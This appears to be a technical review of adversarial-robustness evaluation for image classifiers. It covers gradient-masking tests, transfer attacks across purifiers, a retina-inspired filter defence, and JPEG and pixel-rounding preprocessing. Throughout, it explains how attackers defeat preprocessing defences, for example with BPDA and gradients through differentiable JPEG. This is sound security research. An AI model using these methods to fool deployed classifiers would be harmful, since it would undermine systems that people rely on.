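PGD takes more steps than FGSM, so it should fool more images. If it fools fewer, it has probably got stuck. Comparing the two attacks doesn't detect the simplest form of gradient masking, where the gradient is exactly zero and both attacks fail.

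The attack's success rate should also rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. At an L-infinity budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including a clean photograph of a different class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marked ballots, found that one network still had 16% accuracy at this budget under an iterated attack. A working attack would have reduced accuracy to zero, and the study traced the failure to the attack's loss function.

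*Ensemble everything everywhere* shows that passing this test means little. With no limit on the changes, an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients could guide an attack, and they could over long distances. But within 8/255, the loss was so jagged that simple gradient steps made no progress.

An attacker who knows the whole pipeline can do anything that one who knows less can, so a gradient attack should do better than a search that sees only scores or labels, or than images borrowed from an attack on another model. In the 2018 study, one defence re-encoded colours as strings of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it was 80% accurate against its creators' gradient attack but only 67% accurate against borrowed images. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training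 achieves alone.

The comparison is reliable only if both attacks are strong. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from differences in score between nearby points. PGD did better on every type of model but one, and the paper concludes that those types have no masking. But for most models SPSA used only 16 samples per estimate, on images with 784 pixels. An estimate from 16 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so PGD could do better than SPSA even with rather poor gradients.

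Random sampling is weaker still, so its successes are the strongest evidence that an attack has failed. If one of 100,000 random changes within the budget alters the label and PGD found no such change, PGD is not working. A random search that finds nothing is almost no evidence that the boundary is distant, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

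A programming mistake may also cause a suspicious result. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image on the attack's path, even when it did not fool the classifier and an earlier one did. They propose automatic indicators that distinguish such errors from a bad loss surface. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking comes in degrees but most tests give only a yes or no, and proposes metrics for its extent. The staged attack by Zhang and colleagues supports that view, since accuracy fell a little further with each obstacle they removed.

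### Planting a boundary within reach

All these tests wait for something to look wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised one that creates a situation with a known answer. They alter the classifier so that every tested image has an adversarial example within the budget, and then see whether the attack finds it:

1. Sample many points well inside the budget around an image, and at least one exactly at its edge.
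2. Run these points through the defence and every layer of the network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier, starting from the image.

Planting a boundary leaves the defence and nearly all of the network unchanged, so whatever masked the gradients before should still mask them. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images and does clearly better than random sampling. If random sampling does about as well, the planted boundary was too easy to find.

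Zimmermann and colleagues tried this test on thirteen published defences whose original evaluations later turned out to be too weak. It flagged eleven of those evaluations. In one case, the original attack found the planted boundary for only 4% of images, because the network's normalisation statistics kept changing during the attack. Correcting this and running the attack for more steps let it find the planted boundary every time, and reduced accuracy on the real defence from 60.15% to at most 1%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the attack from its original evaluation found a planted boundary only 60% of the time.

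In one of the two misses, the evaluation used a sound attack but aimed it away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test didn't reveal this error because the predicted and true labels always agree in the altered classifier. In the other miss, random sampling already found the planted boundary more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

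Preprocessing adds a further difficulty in step 3. If T maps the inner and edge points to nearly the same output, no last layer can separate them and the test skips the image. This leaves only the images on which T removed the least, and an attack might succeed on these and still fail on the rest.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

If an image made against one purifier also fools a second, its distance from the original image is an upper bound on the second pipeline's adversarial distance. Finding this bound doesn't require the second purifier's gradient.

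Wang and colleagues used this on a large scale in July 2026. They put eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50: two filters, JPEG and five diffusion methods. The attack never queried these eight. It ran 40 steps of PGD through a ninth purifier, a diffusion model with only three denoising steps, and averaged five gradients at each PGD step.

At a budget of 4/255, the images fooled the eight purifiers 79.5% of the time on average, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2% (the average is 80.4% if the classifier with no purifier is included). PGD against the classifier alone had fooled the same purifiers only 5 to 33% of the time. Some of the successes may be ordinary errors, since accuracy on clean images was 87.0% to 97.8%, but these are too few to explain the result. Each pipeline's boundary therefore lay within 4/255 of at least half of the images.

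The eight boundaries seem to coincide in some places close to the images and differ elsewhere. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, interpret transfer between models as a sign that different algorithms learn similar boundaries, but here the attacks transferred much better in one direction than in the other. When Wang and colleagues made the images through a mean filter instead, the images fooled both filter defences every time but DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, little more than its error rate on clean images. Changes that survive diffusion mostly survive filtering too, while many that defeat a filter disappear in diffusion. The weak transfer from the mean filter also shows that the classifier the defences share can't fully explain the results.

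To explain the overlap, Wang and colleagues drew sensitivity maps. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 16/255, five times for each image. They scored each output value of the purifier 0 if it barely moved, −1 if it always moved in the same direction regardless of how the input changed, and +1 otherwise. They say that only the +1 locations remain useful to an attacker. The maps of every pair of purifiers had a positive cosine similarity.

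This is weaker evidence than the attacks. Two maps can be similar just because most of their entries are +1. If each had 70% of its entries at +1 and the rest at 0, in places chosen independently, their similarity would be about 0.7 with no shared pattern. The maps also record how T responds to random changes four times as large as the attack's budget, and they leave out the classifier, so they can't locate a boundary.

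### What a passed test is worth

Failing a diagnostic test proves that the attack was inadequate. This is often taken as proof of masking, but the cause may be a bug, and the failure doesn't show that the boundary is close. A faulty PGD program would fail these tests even on an adversarially trained network, and that network would be no less robust. Passing all the tests doesn't prove robustness either. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof, in which an error on line 9 removes the reason to believe the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

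Each test rules out certain ways of missing the boundary, but a new defence may cause a miss in some other way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose creators had already tried attacks designed for them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that designing such attacks cannot be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) likewise finds no unified procedure that detects masking in both deterministic and randomised defences.

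A researcher can attack each image in several unrelated ways and count it as robust only if it survives them all, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the true robust accuracy is zero. For *Ensemble everything everywhere*, two separately built attacks left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 10.9% of images survived both. The small difference suggests that each attack had found most of the images that can be fooled within the budget. A third attack could still lower the figure, but no later result can raise it as long as the attacked images stay within the budget.

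## Does a round, closed region around an image show robustness?

A round, closed region of correct labels centred on the image means that the boundary lies within the plotted slice on every side, although it can look like a sign of protection. Yue and colleagues found such regions after putting a model of the retina in front of an image classifier, and suggested that this shape might explain why attacks failed. In the paper's discussion, they report that when the gradient passes through the retina model, the attacks succeed and the round region no longer forms.

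### How the filter works

Gap junctions are channels that let electrical signals pass directly between neighbouring cells. Trenholm and Awatramani explain in *Myriad Roles for Gap Junctions in Retinal Circuits* that these channels extend the area from which a cell collects information. In the retina's light-sensitive cells, this averages out some of the noise.

The model, called the G-filter, has one cell for each pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of cell i follows

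c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L (Vᵢ − E_L) + g · Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ(t)

Here c is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage towards a fixed level, E_L. The second is the current from up to four neighbours, which grows with the difference in voltage and with the conductance g of the gap junctions. The third is the current that light produces. The filter processes an image in four steps:

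1. Turn each pixel's brightness into a current that changes over time.
2. Simulate all the cells together for 300 milliseconds.
3. Keep the largest absolute voltage that each cell reaches.
4. Rescale these values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and pass the result to the classifier.

In *A simple blind-denoising filter inspired by electrically coupled photoreceptors in the retina*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested the filter, originally a denoiser, on photographs with random noise. It did better than an ordinary Gaussian blur on the heaviest Gaussian noise, with a PSNR of 19.5 decibels to the blur's 16.8, but worse on the lightest, with 23.4 to the blur's 24.6.

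The G-filter is mostly a blur, because its equation is linear in both the voltages and the pixel values. With the published constants and a junction conductance of 5 nanosiemens, a chessboard pattern of alternating pixels keeps about a thirtieth as much of its strength as a very broad pattern does, and a wave eight pixels long keeps about a third as much. Step 4 then stretches the contrast of the blurred image, which magnifies whatever is left of an attacker's change. No step uses rounding or randomness, so an attacker can differentiate the filter almost everywhere.

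### Attacks that left the filter out

Yue and colleagues trained three networks on filtered grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images and kept the filter fixed throughout. They also trained versions with "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white before filtering. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Network behind the G-filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, after noise training | PGD, after noise training |
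|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94 | 47.52 | 75.71 | 83.09 |
| VGG19 | 70.89 | 68.41 | 69.92 | 69.13 |
| Inception V3 | 56.04 | 43.61 | 79.44 | 84.98 |

With JPEG compression or coarser rounding instead of the G-filter, accuracy fell to about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD. Such a large advantage for a blur is surprising, because *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues) describes earlier robustness gains from filtering or noise alone as modest.

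The way Yue and colleagues made the attacks explains much of the advantage. Following Guo and colleagues, they gave the unfiltered image to the base classifier f, used f's gradient to change the image, and applied the filter only afterwards. This attack is even weaker than BPDA with the identity as its stand-in, which computes f's gradient at the filtered image. Their gradient came from unfiltered images, which f was not trained on.

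The procedure also favours preprocessors that change the image a lot. JPEG at the quality setting used here returns nearly the same picture, so an attack on f mostly still works after compression. The G-filter changes the picture much more, so an attack that ignores it loses more of its effect, wherever the pipeline's boundary is. The comparison with adversarial training was also uneven, because an adversarially trained network has no preprocessing step and the procedure attacked it with its true gradient.

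After noise training, ResNet50 and Inception V3 were both more accurate under PGD than under FGSM (83.09% versus 75.71% for ResNet50). This is a reason for caution, because PGD should have fooled more images. It took 30 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, while FGSM took a single step and changed each value by 0.015.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the normal pattern. Accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after twenty, and doubling the budget cut it to 10.70%. Accuracy was 59.17% on images made by attacking another network, so the attack that used the network's own gradient was stronger, as expected.

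The reversal in the retina study doesn't prove by itself that the filter masks gradients. PGD should beat FGSM when both attacks use the gradient of the whole pipeline, but the study's attacks did not. PGD may have fitted its changes more closely than FGSM did to f's response to unfiltered images, so that less of their effect survived filtering. Either way, the PGD result is weak evidence of how far the pipeline's boundary is from the image.

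Noise training did not help every network. Yue and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but VGG19 lost about one point under FGSM and gained less than one under PGD.

### What the picture shows

The horizontal axis of the 41-by-41 slices, which reach 0.4 along each axis, is f's loss gradient averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) uses the same kind of axis and explains that averaging gives a more informative direction because the raw gradient is very noisy. The vertical axis is unclear because the retina study's results section describes it as a random direction at right angles to the first, while its methods section describes it as what remains of the raw gradient after removing the component along the first axis.

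For a picture of a truck, ResNet50's boundary was very close to the centre of the slice with no defence, with JPEG or with coarser rounding. With adversarial training, the correct region covered the whole square. With the G-filter, the boundary was roughly a circle around the image. Yue and colleagues then redrew the slices as PGD changed the image over 100 steps. The circle stayed almost the same, while the correct regions of the other classifiers moved away from the centre.

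The adversarially trained network has the better picture when judged by distance. Its boundary is at least 0.4 from the image in every direction of the plane, whereas the boundary of a circle that fits inside the square is at most 0.4 away. If the plane lies before the filter, 0.4 is a short distance, because a PGD change of 0.03 to each of a grey image's 1,024 values has an L2 length of 0.96.

The circle's stability isn't strong evidence either. PGD followed the gradient of f without the filter. If the filter removed most of each change, the classifier received nearly the same image after 100 steps as at the start, so the area around that image would look much the same.

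A circle is also an odd shape to find in a plane that contains the loss gradient. Near a fairly flat boundary, moving along the gradient leads to a wrong label and moving the opposite way leads deeper into the correct region, so the slice shows a boundary on one side only. In a circle, a step of the same length in either direction produces a wrong label. The boundary may really curve around the image, or the gradient used for the axis may contain little information about where the boundary is.

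It is unclear which boundary the slices show. According to the methods section, Yue and colleagues filtered the test images first, so the plane would lie after the filter and the slices would show only f's boundary. But the results section describes the centre as the input image and the other points as changed versions of the original, which would put the plane before the filter, and the slices would then show the pipeline's boundary.

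### Two scores that leave out size

To compare the regions across all the test images, Yue and colleagues took the largest connected block of correct labels in each slice, filled in any holes and traced its contour. They calculated two scores from the contour:

- the gravity distance, which is the distance from the image to the average position of the contour points
- the dispersion, which is the standard deviation of the contour points' distances from the image.

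If rᵢ is the distance of contour point i from the image, r̄ is the average of these distances and n is the number of points, the dispersion is

√( (1/n) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

The G-filter had small, stable values on both scores, while the other methods' values rose quickly under PGD. But neither score measures how far the boundary is from the image. Circles with radii of 0.04 and 0.4 both score essentially zero on each, although the second boundary is ten times as far away. A correct region that fills the square would have a dispersion of about 2.5 grid steps, if the edge of the square counts as its contour, so a tiny circle would score better on dispersion than a region with no visible boundary.

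Filling in the holes can hide a failure. If the classifier mislabels the image and everything just around it but correctly labels a ring farther out, the procedure counts the whole disc as correct and gives it excellent scores.

The two scores are also inconsistent when no point in the slice has the correct label. Dispersion is then recorded as 0, the same as for a perfect circle, while gravity distance takes its maximum of 28.3 grid steps. If a defence has a dispersion of 4 on every image and a stronger attack leaves half of them with no correct region, its average dispersion falls to 2, which counts as an improvement. Such failures probably don't explain the G-filter's low dispersion, because they would have raised its gravity distance, which stayed small. But dispersion is hard to interpret without knowing how many images have no correct region.

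### Why DeepFool needed so many steps

Yue and colleagues also ran DeepFool on each classifier. The average change for the G-filter was the second largest of the five methods, but DeepFool needed more than ten times as many steps to find it. As one possible explanation, they conjecture that the image sits at the bottom of a deep well, where an attack can't quickly identify the best direction.

A simpler explanation is that DeepFool used one boundary to choose its steps and another to decide when to stop. It took its scores and gradients from f on unfiltered images, but stopped only when f mislabelled the filtered image.

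Suppose an input has the value 1, f switches class at 0, and the filter moves the pipeline's boundary to −0.5. The adversarial distance rises from 1 to 1.5. DeepFool's first step, with its usual extra 2%, takes the input to −0.02, just past f's boundary. The pipeline's label hasn't changed, so the search continues. But the length of each step depends on the distance to f's boundary, which is now only 0.02. The next four steps take the input only to −0.04, −0.08, −0.16 and −0.33, and the sixth takes it to −0.67, which changes the pipeline's label. DeepFool needs six steps instead of one, although the adversarial distance is only 50% larger and the example contains no well.

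The stopping rule makes the averages harder to interpret. If DeepFool had not succeeded after 100 steps, Yue and colleagues recorded the size of its change to the image as an approximation of the adversarial distance. That change did not alter the label, so its size isn't an upper bound on the distance. Failures on a minority of images could also account for most of the extra steps. If a quarter of the images reached the limit and the rest needed two steps each, the average would be 26.5 steps, more than 13 times the usual two.

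Even if every search had succeeded, a slower attack would not make the classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues give the example of two equally robust defences, one of which takes a second to fool and the other ten seconds. A well that hides the best direction for an attack would also be a form of gradient masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar effect in networks that learn to mask their gradients during training. Their loss surface becomes sharply curved near the data points, which obscures the direction an attack needs.

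The other evidence for the well comes from three-dimensional plots of PGD's path, which was nearly straight for the other methods and stayed in a small area for the G-filter. However, each plotted point represents the direction of the smoothed gradient at one PGD step, scaled to a length of 1 and reduced from 1,024 dimensions to three, not an image. A small path suggests that this direction changed little, which would also happen if the filter removed most of each change. The path doesn't show how far the attack moved the image or how far the image was from the boundary.

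### When the gradient passes through the filter

To study the filter more closely, Yue and colleagues rewrote it as a recurrent neural network with 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond of the simulation. This version computes the same kind of output but lets a gradient pass back to the original pixels.

With a junction conductance of 5 nanosiemens, the round region developed over the first 60 milliseconds and then stayed stable. With 0.5 nanosiemens, it did not form for most images. Weaker junctions blur the image less, so this result fits the explanation that attacks lose their effect when the filter changes the image a lot. The region is stable partly because step 3 keeps only each cell's largest voltage so far. Almost all cells reach their peak between 60 and 120 milliseconds, after which their output can't change.

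When Yue and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD the gradient through this network, both attacks succeeded, and the changes the attacks made looked similar to those made against an unprotected network. The round region didn't form, and the gain in robustness disappeared. Yue and colleagues conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient through nonlinear operations.

The masking can occur without much nonlinearity, since the filter is mostly a linear blur. The earlier attacks had no gradient through the filter because the procedure left it out.

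The paper is inconsistent about whether the gradient passed through the filter during the attack or during training. Its introduction attributes the loss of robustness to gradients passing through the filter while the network trains, but its discussion describes giving the gradient to the attacks. If only the attacks changed, the pipeline labels every image as before and its boundary has not moved, so the round region must have disappeared because the new gradient led to a different plane. If the training changed as well, the two sets of slices show different classifiers, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the new training from that of the new attack.

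The discussion doesn't give an accuracy for the successful attacks. The filter may still move the boundary away from some images, as blurring can, but the published accuracies of 44 to 85% don't measure that effect.

### Does biology limit the attacker?

Yue and colleagues reply that the brain's cortex sends no feedback to the retina, and that the visual system probably uses this to defend itself. But how signals travel in an animal doesn't limit what an attacker can compute. To attack the pipeline, an attacker needs only a copy of the filter, and the paper gives its equation and constants. If the attacker lacked a copy, the protection would come from secrecy rather than the one-way flow of signals.

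Attacks on real visual systems work in the same way. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put a differentiable model of the retina in front of ten networks, which blurred the edges of an image more than the centre, as the eye does. They attacked all ten networks through this layer and showed the resulting images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The changes influenced which of two classes people chose, even though the attack had no access to their brains. This doesn't mean that people are as easy to fool as ordinary networks, because the changes were as large as 32 levels out of 255 in the main test, four times the usual budget, and the brief display made mistakes more likely.

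Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested neurons about six processing stages into a monkey's visual system. Over six days, they fitted a network to the responses of 21 sites, attacked the network, showed the monkey the changed images and refitted the network to the new responses. The signals had passed through a real retina with all its gap junctions. The sites were about ten times less sensitive to small changes than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The study measured individual sites, not the animal's final decision about what it saw. The measured sensitivities are lower bounds, because a better model of the neurons could only have produced stronger attacks.

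Yue and colleagues add that a complete retina is much more nonlinear than their filter and should therefore be highly robust. But nonlinearity can just as easily disable the attack without making the network robust. An earlier defence, inspired by how nerve cells combine signals, pushed a network's units to the extremes of their range. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small network this way, and it kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM. For 97.9% of the images, however, the computed gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM had not changed the image. They recomputed the gradient with a less steep unit response, which kept it from rounding to zero. Attacking the original network with this gradient reduced its accuracy to 1.7%.

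## Does image compression enlarge or shrink the region of the correct class?

JPEG compression seems to both enlarge and shrink the region of the correct class. It restores the correct label to many images that an attacker has altered, as if the region had grown, but in two-dimensional slices the region shrinks as compression gets stronger. Both can happen because compression can move the boundary away from an image in one direction and closer in another. Robustness depends on the distance to the pipeline's nearest boundary, and the strongest attacks on pipelines with JPEG compression have found one very close to nearly every image.

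### Why compression looks like a defence

JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns because, as *Feature Distillation* (2018) notes, people are less sensitive to fine detail than to broad shapes. A lower quality setting makes the steps larger.

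Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that most image datasets consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that an attacker's change almost certainly produces an image that no JPEG file would contain, so compressing it again might bring it back to where the training data lie. They attacked an early ImageNet network with FGSM and then compressed the images at quality 75. The network was 58% accurate on clean images. A change of one colour level cut this to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. Compression recovered much less accuracy after larger changes, raising it from 11% to 26% at five levels and from 9% to 17% at ten.

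Dziugaite and colleagues also took the changes JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added the shuffled changes to the attacked image instead of compressing it. Accuracy was then only 7%, so the benefit comes from the pattern of JPEG's changes, not just from their size. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the loss of fine detail.

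*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that even JPEG at quality 100 helps a great deal against DeepFool. This reflects how DeepFool works more than any strength of JPEG, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance can push the image back across.

In all these experiments, the attacker ignored the compression, but one who accounts for it can put the change where JPEG will keep it. At quality 50, JPEG's standard rounding step is 11 for one of the broadest brightness patterns and 99 for the finest. If a block contains neither pattern, the attacker has to add the broad one at a strength of 5.5, or the fine one at 49.5, before JPEG keeps any of it. Moving every pixel in the block by one level, up or down to match the pattern, raises the pattern's strength by about 6.6. The attacker therefore has to change each pixel by less than one level for JPEG to keep the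 broad pattern, but by about 7.5 levels for the fine one.

### Rounding works when the data are well separated

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied a simpler step, which rounds each pixel value to one of k levels. They attacked the whole pipeline with BPDA, using a smooth version of the rounding as the stand-in. In these results the base classifier is the same with and without rounding, so any difference comes from the preprocessing:

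| Data and base classifier | Levels | Budget | Clean accuracy, without → with rounding | Accuracy under attack, without → with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 0.3 | 99.2 → 98.8% | 0.0 → 75.4% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2 | 0.3 | 98.4 → 98.2% | 92.7 → 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarially trained | 2 | 0.1 | 86.3 → 82.7% | 71.5 → 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8 | 2/255 | 95.0 → 83.7% | 4.2 → 9.1% |
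| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2 | 2/255 | 95.0 → 38.3% | 4.2 → 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8 | 8/255 | 87.3 → 86.5% | 45.5 → 46.8% |

Rounding improved robustness a lot on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, it made the adversarially trained network less robust. On CIFAR-10, it helped little unless it also ruined accuracy on clean images.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the pixel values separate into clusters. Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the class alternates between two options across many narrow intervals of brightness. Any choice of rounding levels then causes at least one of two problems. With fewer levels than intervals, images from both classes are rounded to the same level, which lowers clean accuracy. With as many levels as intervals, the levels are so close together that a small change moves an image to the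 next one.

Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. When each pixel is rounded to one of those two levels, an attacker could flip only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues chose 300 colours to suit the dataset, but an attacker could still produce about 300²⁷⁶ rounded versions of the median image. With these colours, the ordinary network was 7.6% accurate under attack.

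The small number of reachable versions also makes a proof possible for MNIST. Chen and colleagues list every rounded image that an attacker could produce from a digit and run the base classifier on all of them. If every label is correct, no attack within the budget can succeed on that digit. This proved 96.4% of the test digits robust at a budget of 0.1, but only 4.3% at 0.3, because most digits then had too many versions to check. The base classifier was apparently the adversarially trained one, so the proof shows that the pipeline is robust but not how much rounding contributes.

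The same reasoning should apply to JPEG, with pattern strengths in place of pixel values. An image that has just been through JPEG is well separated because its pattern strengths are at multiples of the steps, as far as possible from the rounding thresholds. Compressing it again at the same setting would erase small changes. But this requires the blocks to line up, and resizing or cropping the image misaligns them. Dziugaite and colleagues resized and cropped their images before attacking them, and most classifiers also resize photographs.

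### What shrank in the slices

Evans and colleagues argue that compression makes classifiers easier to attack by shrinking the region of the correct class, which they call decision space reduction. Their evidence comes from slices around 100 correctly classified images at JPEG qualities of 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10. They calculated three scores for each slice:

- the region fraction, which is the share of grid points with the correct label
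- the mean margin, which is the average logit margin over the grid
- the negative-margin share, which is the share of grid points with a margin below zero.

As quality fell, the region fraction and the mean margin fell and the negative-margin share rose.

The region fraction and the negative-margin share measure the same thing. The margin is negative exactly when some other class has the highest score, so apart from ties the two add up to one. The mean margin adds information, but it also falls when compression only makes the network less confident.

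The region fraction describes the pipeline because these slices are taken through the input space before compression. Their axes tend to favour the pipeline, but its correct-class region was still smaller, which makes the result more believable.

But a smaller region can have a more distant boundary. Each slice is a square that extends 0.35 from the image in both directions along each axis. Suppose the base classifier's boundary is a straight line across the square, parallel to one side and 0.1 from the image. The correct region then fills 64% of the square. If the pipeline's correct region is a circle of radius 0.2 around the image, it fills only 26% of the square, but its boundary is twice as far from the image.

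Compression can also lower the region fraction by reducing clean accuracy. The network may no longer have labelled all 100 images correctly after compression at quality 10. If compression caused it to mislabel 20 of them across their whole slices, the average would drop by up to 20 percentage points, even if the boundary moved no closer to the other 80. Reporting the region fraction only for images that the network still labels correctly after compression would remove this effect.

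### Does the order of attack and compression matter?

Evans and colleagues then tested compression before and after an attack, using CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and a ResNet-18 with 79.26% clean accuracy. When they compressed the images and then attacked them with FGSM, accuracy was 8.46%. When they attacked first, compression raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%. They conclude that compression shrinks the correct class's region when applied before the attack and partly restores it when applied afterwards.

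In the first experiment, the attacker added η to the compressed image C(x), and the classifier received C(x) + η without further compression. This measures the distance from the anchor point C(x) to the base classifier's boundary. Compression moved the anchor point but not that boundary. This is a reasonable test because someone can download a compressed photograph and alter it before a classifier sees it. But a defender who compresses every input needs to know about the boundary of the whole pipeline, which this experiment did not test.

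The second experiment did test the pipeline, but with an attack that ignored the compression. It shows that the pipeline often gives the correct label at a point where the base classifier doesn't. On a CIFAR image, an FGSM change of 0.03 per value has an L2 length of about 1.7, far beyond the edge of the slices. So the pipeline's region can be smaller than the base classifier's near the image and still extend further in the direction of this particular attack. The order of operations can affect the result without shrinking or restoring the region, because compression disturbs the attacker's change only when it is applied after the attack.

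The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In the text, accuracy under FGSM alone is 23.4% at a budget of 0.03, so attacking after compression would lower accuracy by 15 points more. In one table, accuracy under FGSM alone is 10.03% at the same budget, which reduces the difference to 1.6 points. Another table lists the same 10.03% at a budget of 0.06.

The reported image quality suggests that the attack budget was 0.03 rather than 0.06. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, which gives a PSNR of about 30.5 decibels at 0.03 and 24.4 at 0.06. The table with the 10.03% figure lists 30.22. If so, the 23.38% baseline in the order experiment probably comes from a smaller budget or a different set-up.

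With PGD, the effect was reversed in the main CIFAR-100 results. ResNet-18 had 0.01% accuracy under PGD alone and 4.73% under PGD after JPEG compression. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.12% and 8.91%. In a separate test of several attack budgets, attacks after compression were slightly more effective than ordinary ones. However, the FGSM gap narrowed from 3.9 points at a budget of 0.02 to 0.7 at 0.08, although the text describes it as growing.

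Evans and colleagues also tried PCA compression, which keeps only the main components of an image. On CIFAR-100, FGSM after PCA left ResNet-18 with 9.77% accuracy, almost the same as with FGSM alone. PSNR also barely changed, so PCA had apparently altered these images very little. On ImageNet, a stronger PCA setting cut the same network's clean accuracy from 67.28% to 41.77%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports an earlier objection that PCA compression damages an image's spatial structure.

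JPEG alone also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 80.10% to 66.29%, a loss of 13.8 points. Under FGSM, accuracy was 52.46% without compression and 32.64% when the images were compressed first, a difference of 19.8 points. The lost clean accuracy could account for much of that difference, but one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. JPEG alone used quality 25 by default, while the attacks used quality 55, and FGSM would have fooled the model anyway on some of the images it misclassified because of JPEG. The default perturbation budgets also differed, at 0.01 for FGSM alone and 0.02 for FGSM after JPEG.

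### An inequality the wrong way round

Evans and colleagues support their explanation with a short theoretical argument. Let m be the logit margin at the compressed image, and let L_C and L_f limit how much compression can magnify a change to the image and how fast the classifier's scores can then change. They state that the pipeline's adversarial distance is at most

m / (L_f · L_C)

Their own reasoning leads to the opposite inequality. Like the earlier r/L guarantee, the formula gives a minimum distance, not a maximum (up to a constant factor, because the margin is the difference between two scores).

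Under the corrected inequality, a smaller margin after compression weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that the boundary is closer. The guarantee doesn't apply to JPEG anyway, because JPEG's rounding means it has no finite Lipschitz constant L_C.

### Attacking through the compression

To answer this question, a researcher would have to compare the smallest pixel change that fools the classifier f alone with the smallest that fools the pipeline f(C(x)) at each JPEG quality. Estimating the smallest change for the pipeline requires an attack that uses a gradient through JPEG's rounding step.

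There are several ways to approximate a gradient through JPEG's rounding step. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) replaces only the rounding with the identity when computing the gradient. The transforms before and after the rounding then largely cancel, so the result is close to using the identity for all of JPEG. Replacing the rounding with a smooth curve gives the attacker more information. The curve is nearly flat in the middle of each step, so the gradient is close to zero for a small change that rounding would erase, such as faintly adding a fine pattern that the image lacks.

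However, the curve has to be accurate. *Differentiable JPEG* (2024) finds that earlier approximations were poor at low quality settings because they left out some of JPEG's rounding and limits. Its own approximation was 9.51 decibels of PSNR closer to real JPEG at strong compression.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared these options on ImageNet with a ResNet50 at a budget of 4/255. The pipeline with JPEG was 70.30% accurate on clean images and 65.68% accurate when the attacker ignored the compression. Ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 18.70% with the identity as the stand-in for JPEG, 8.72% with a smooth approximation, and 5.19% with a network trained to imitate JPEG. With the smooth approximation, 400 steps reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

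An older re-test of a defence called SHIELD reached a similar result. SHIELD compresses random patches of an image at different qualities and takes a vote among four networks retrained on JPEG images. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), a group that included some of SHIELD's creators, attacked it through a differentiable JPEG and averaged over the quality settings. They also found that the original evaluation had cropped the images without accounting for this in the attack, and that the cropping contributed significantly to the reported robustness.

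A third study, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025), used Imagenette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet. It attacked JPEG at quality 25 with ten steps of iterated FGSM, which is much like PGD.

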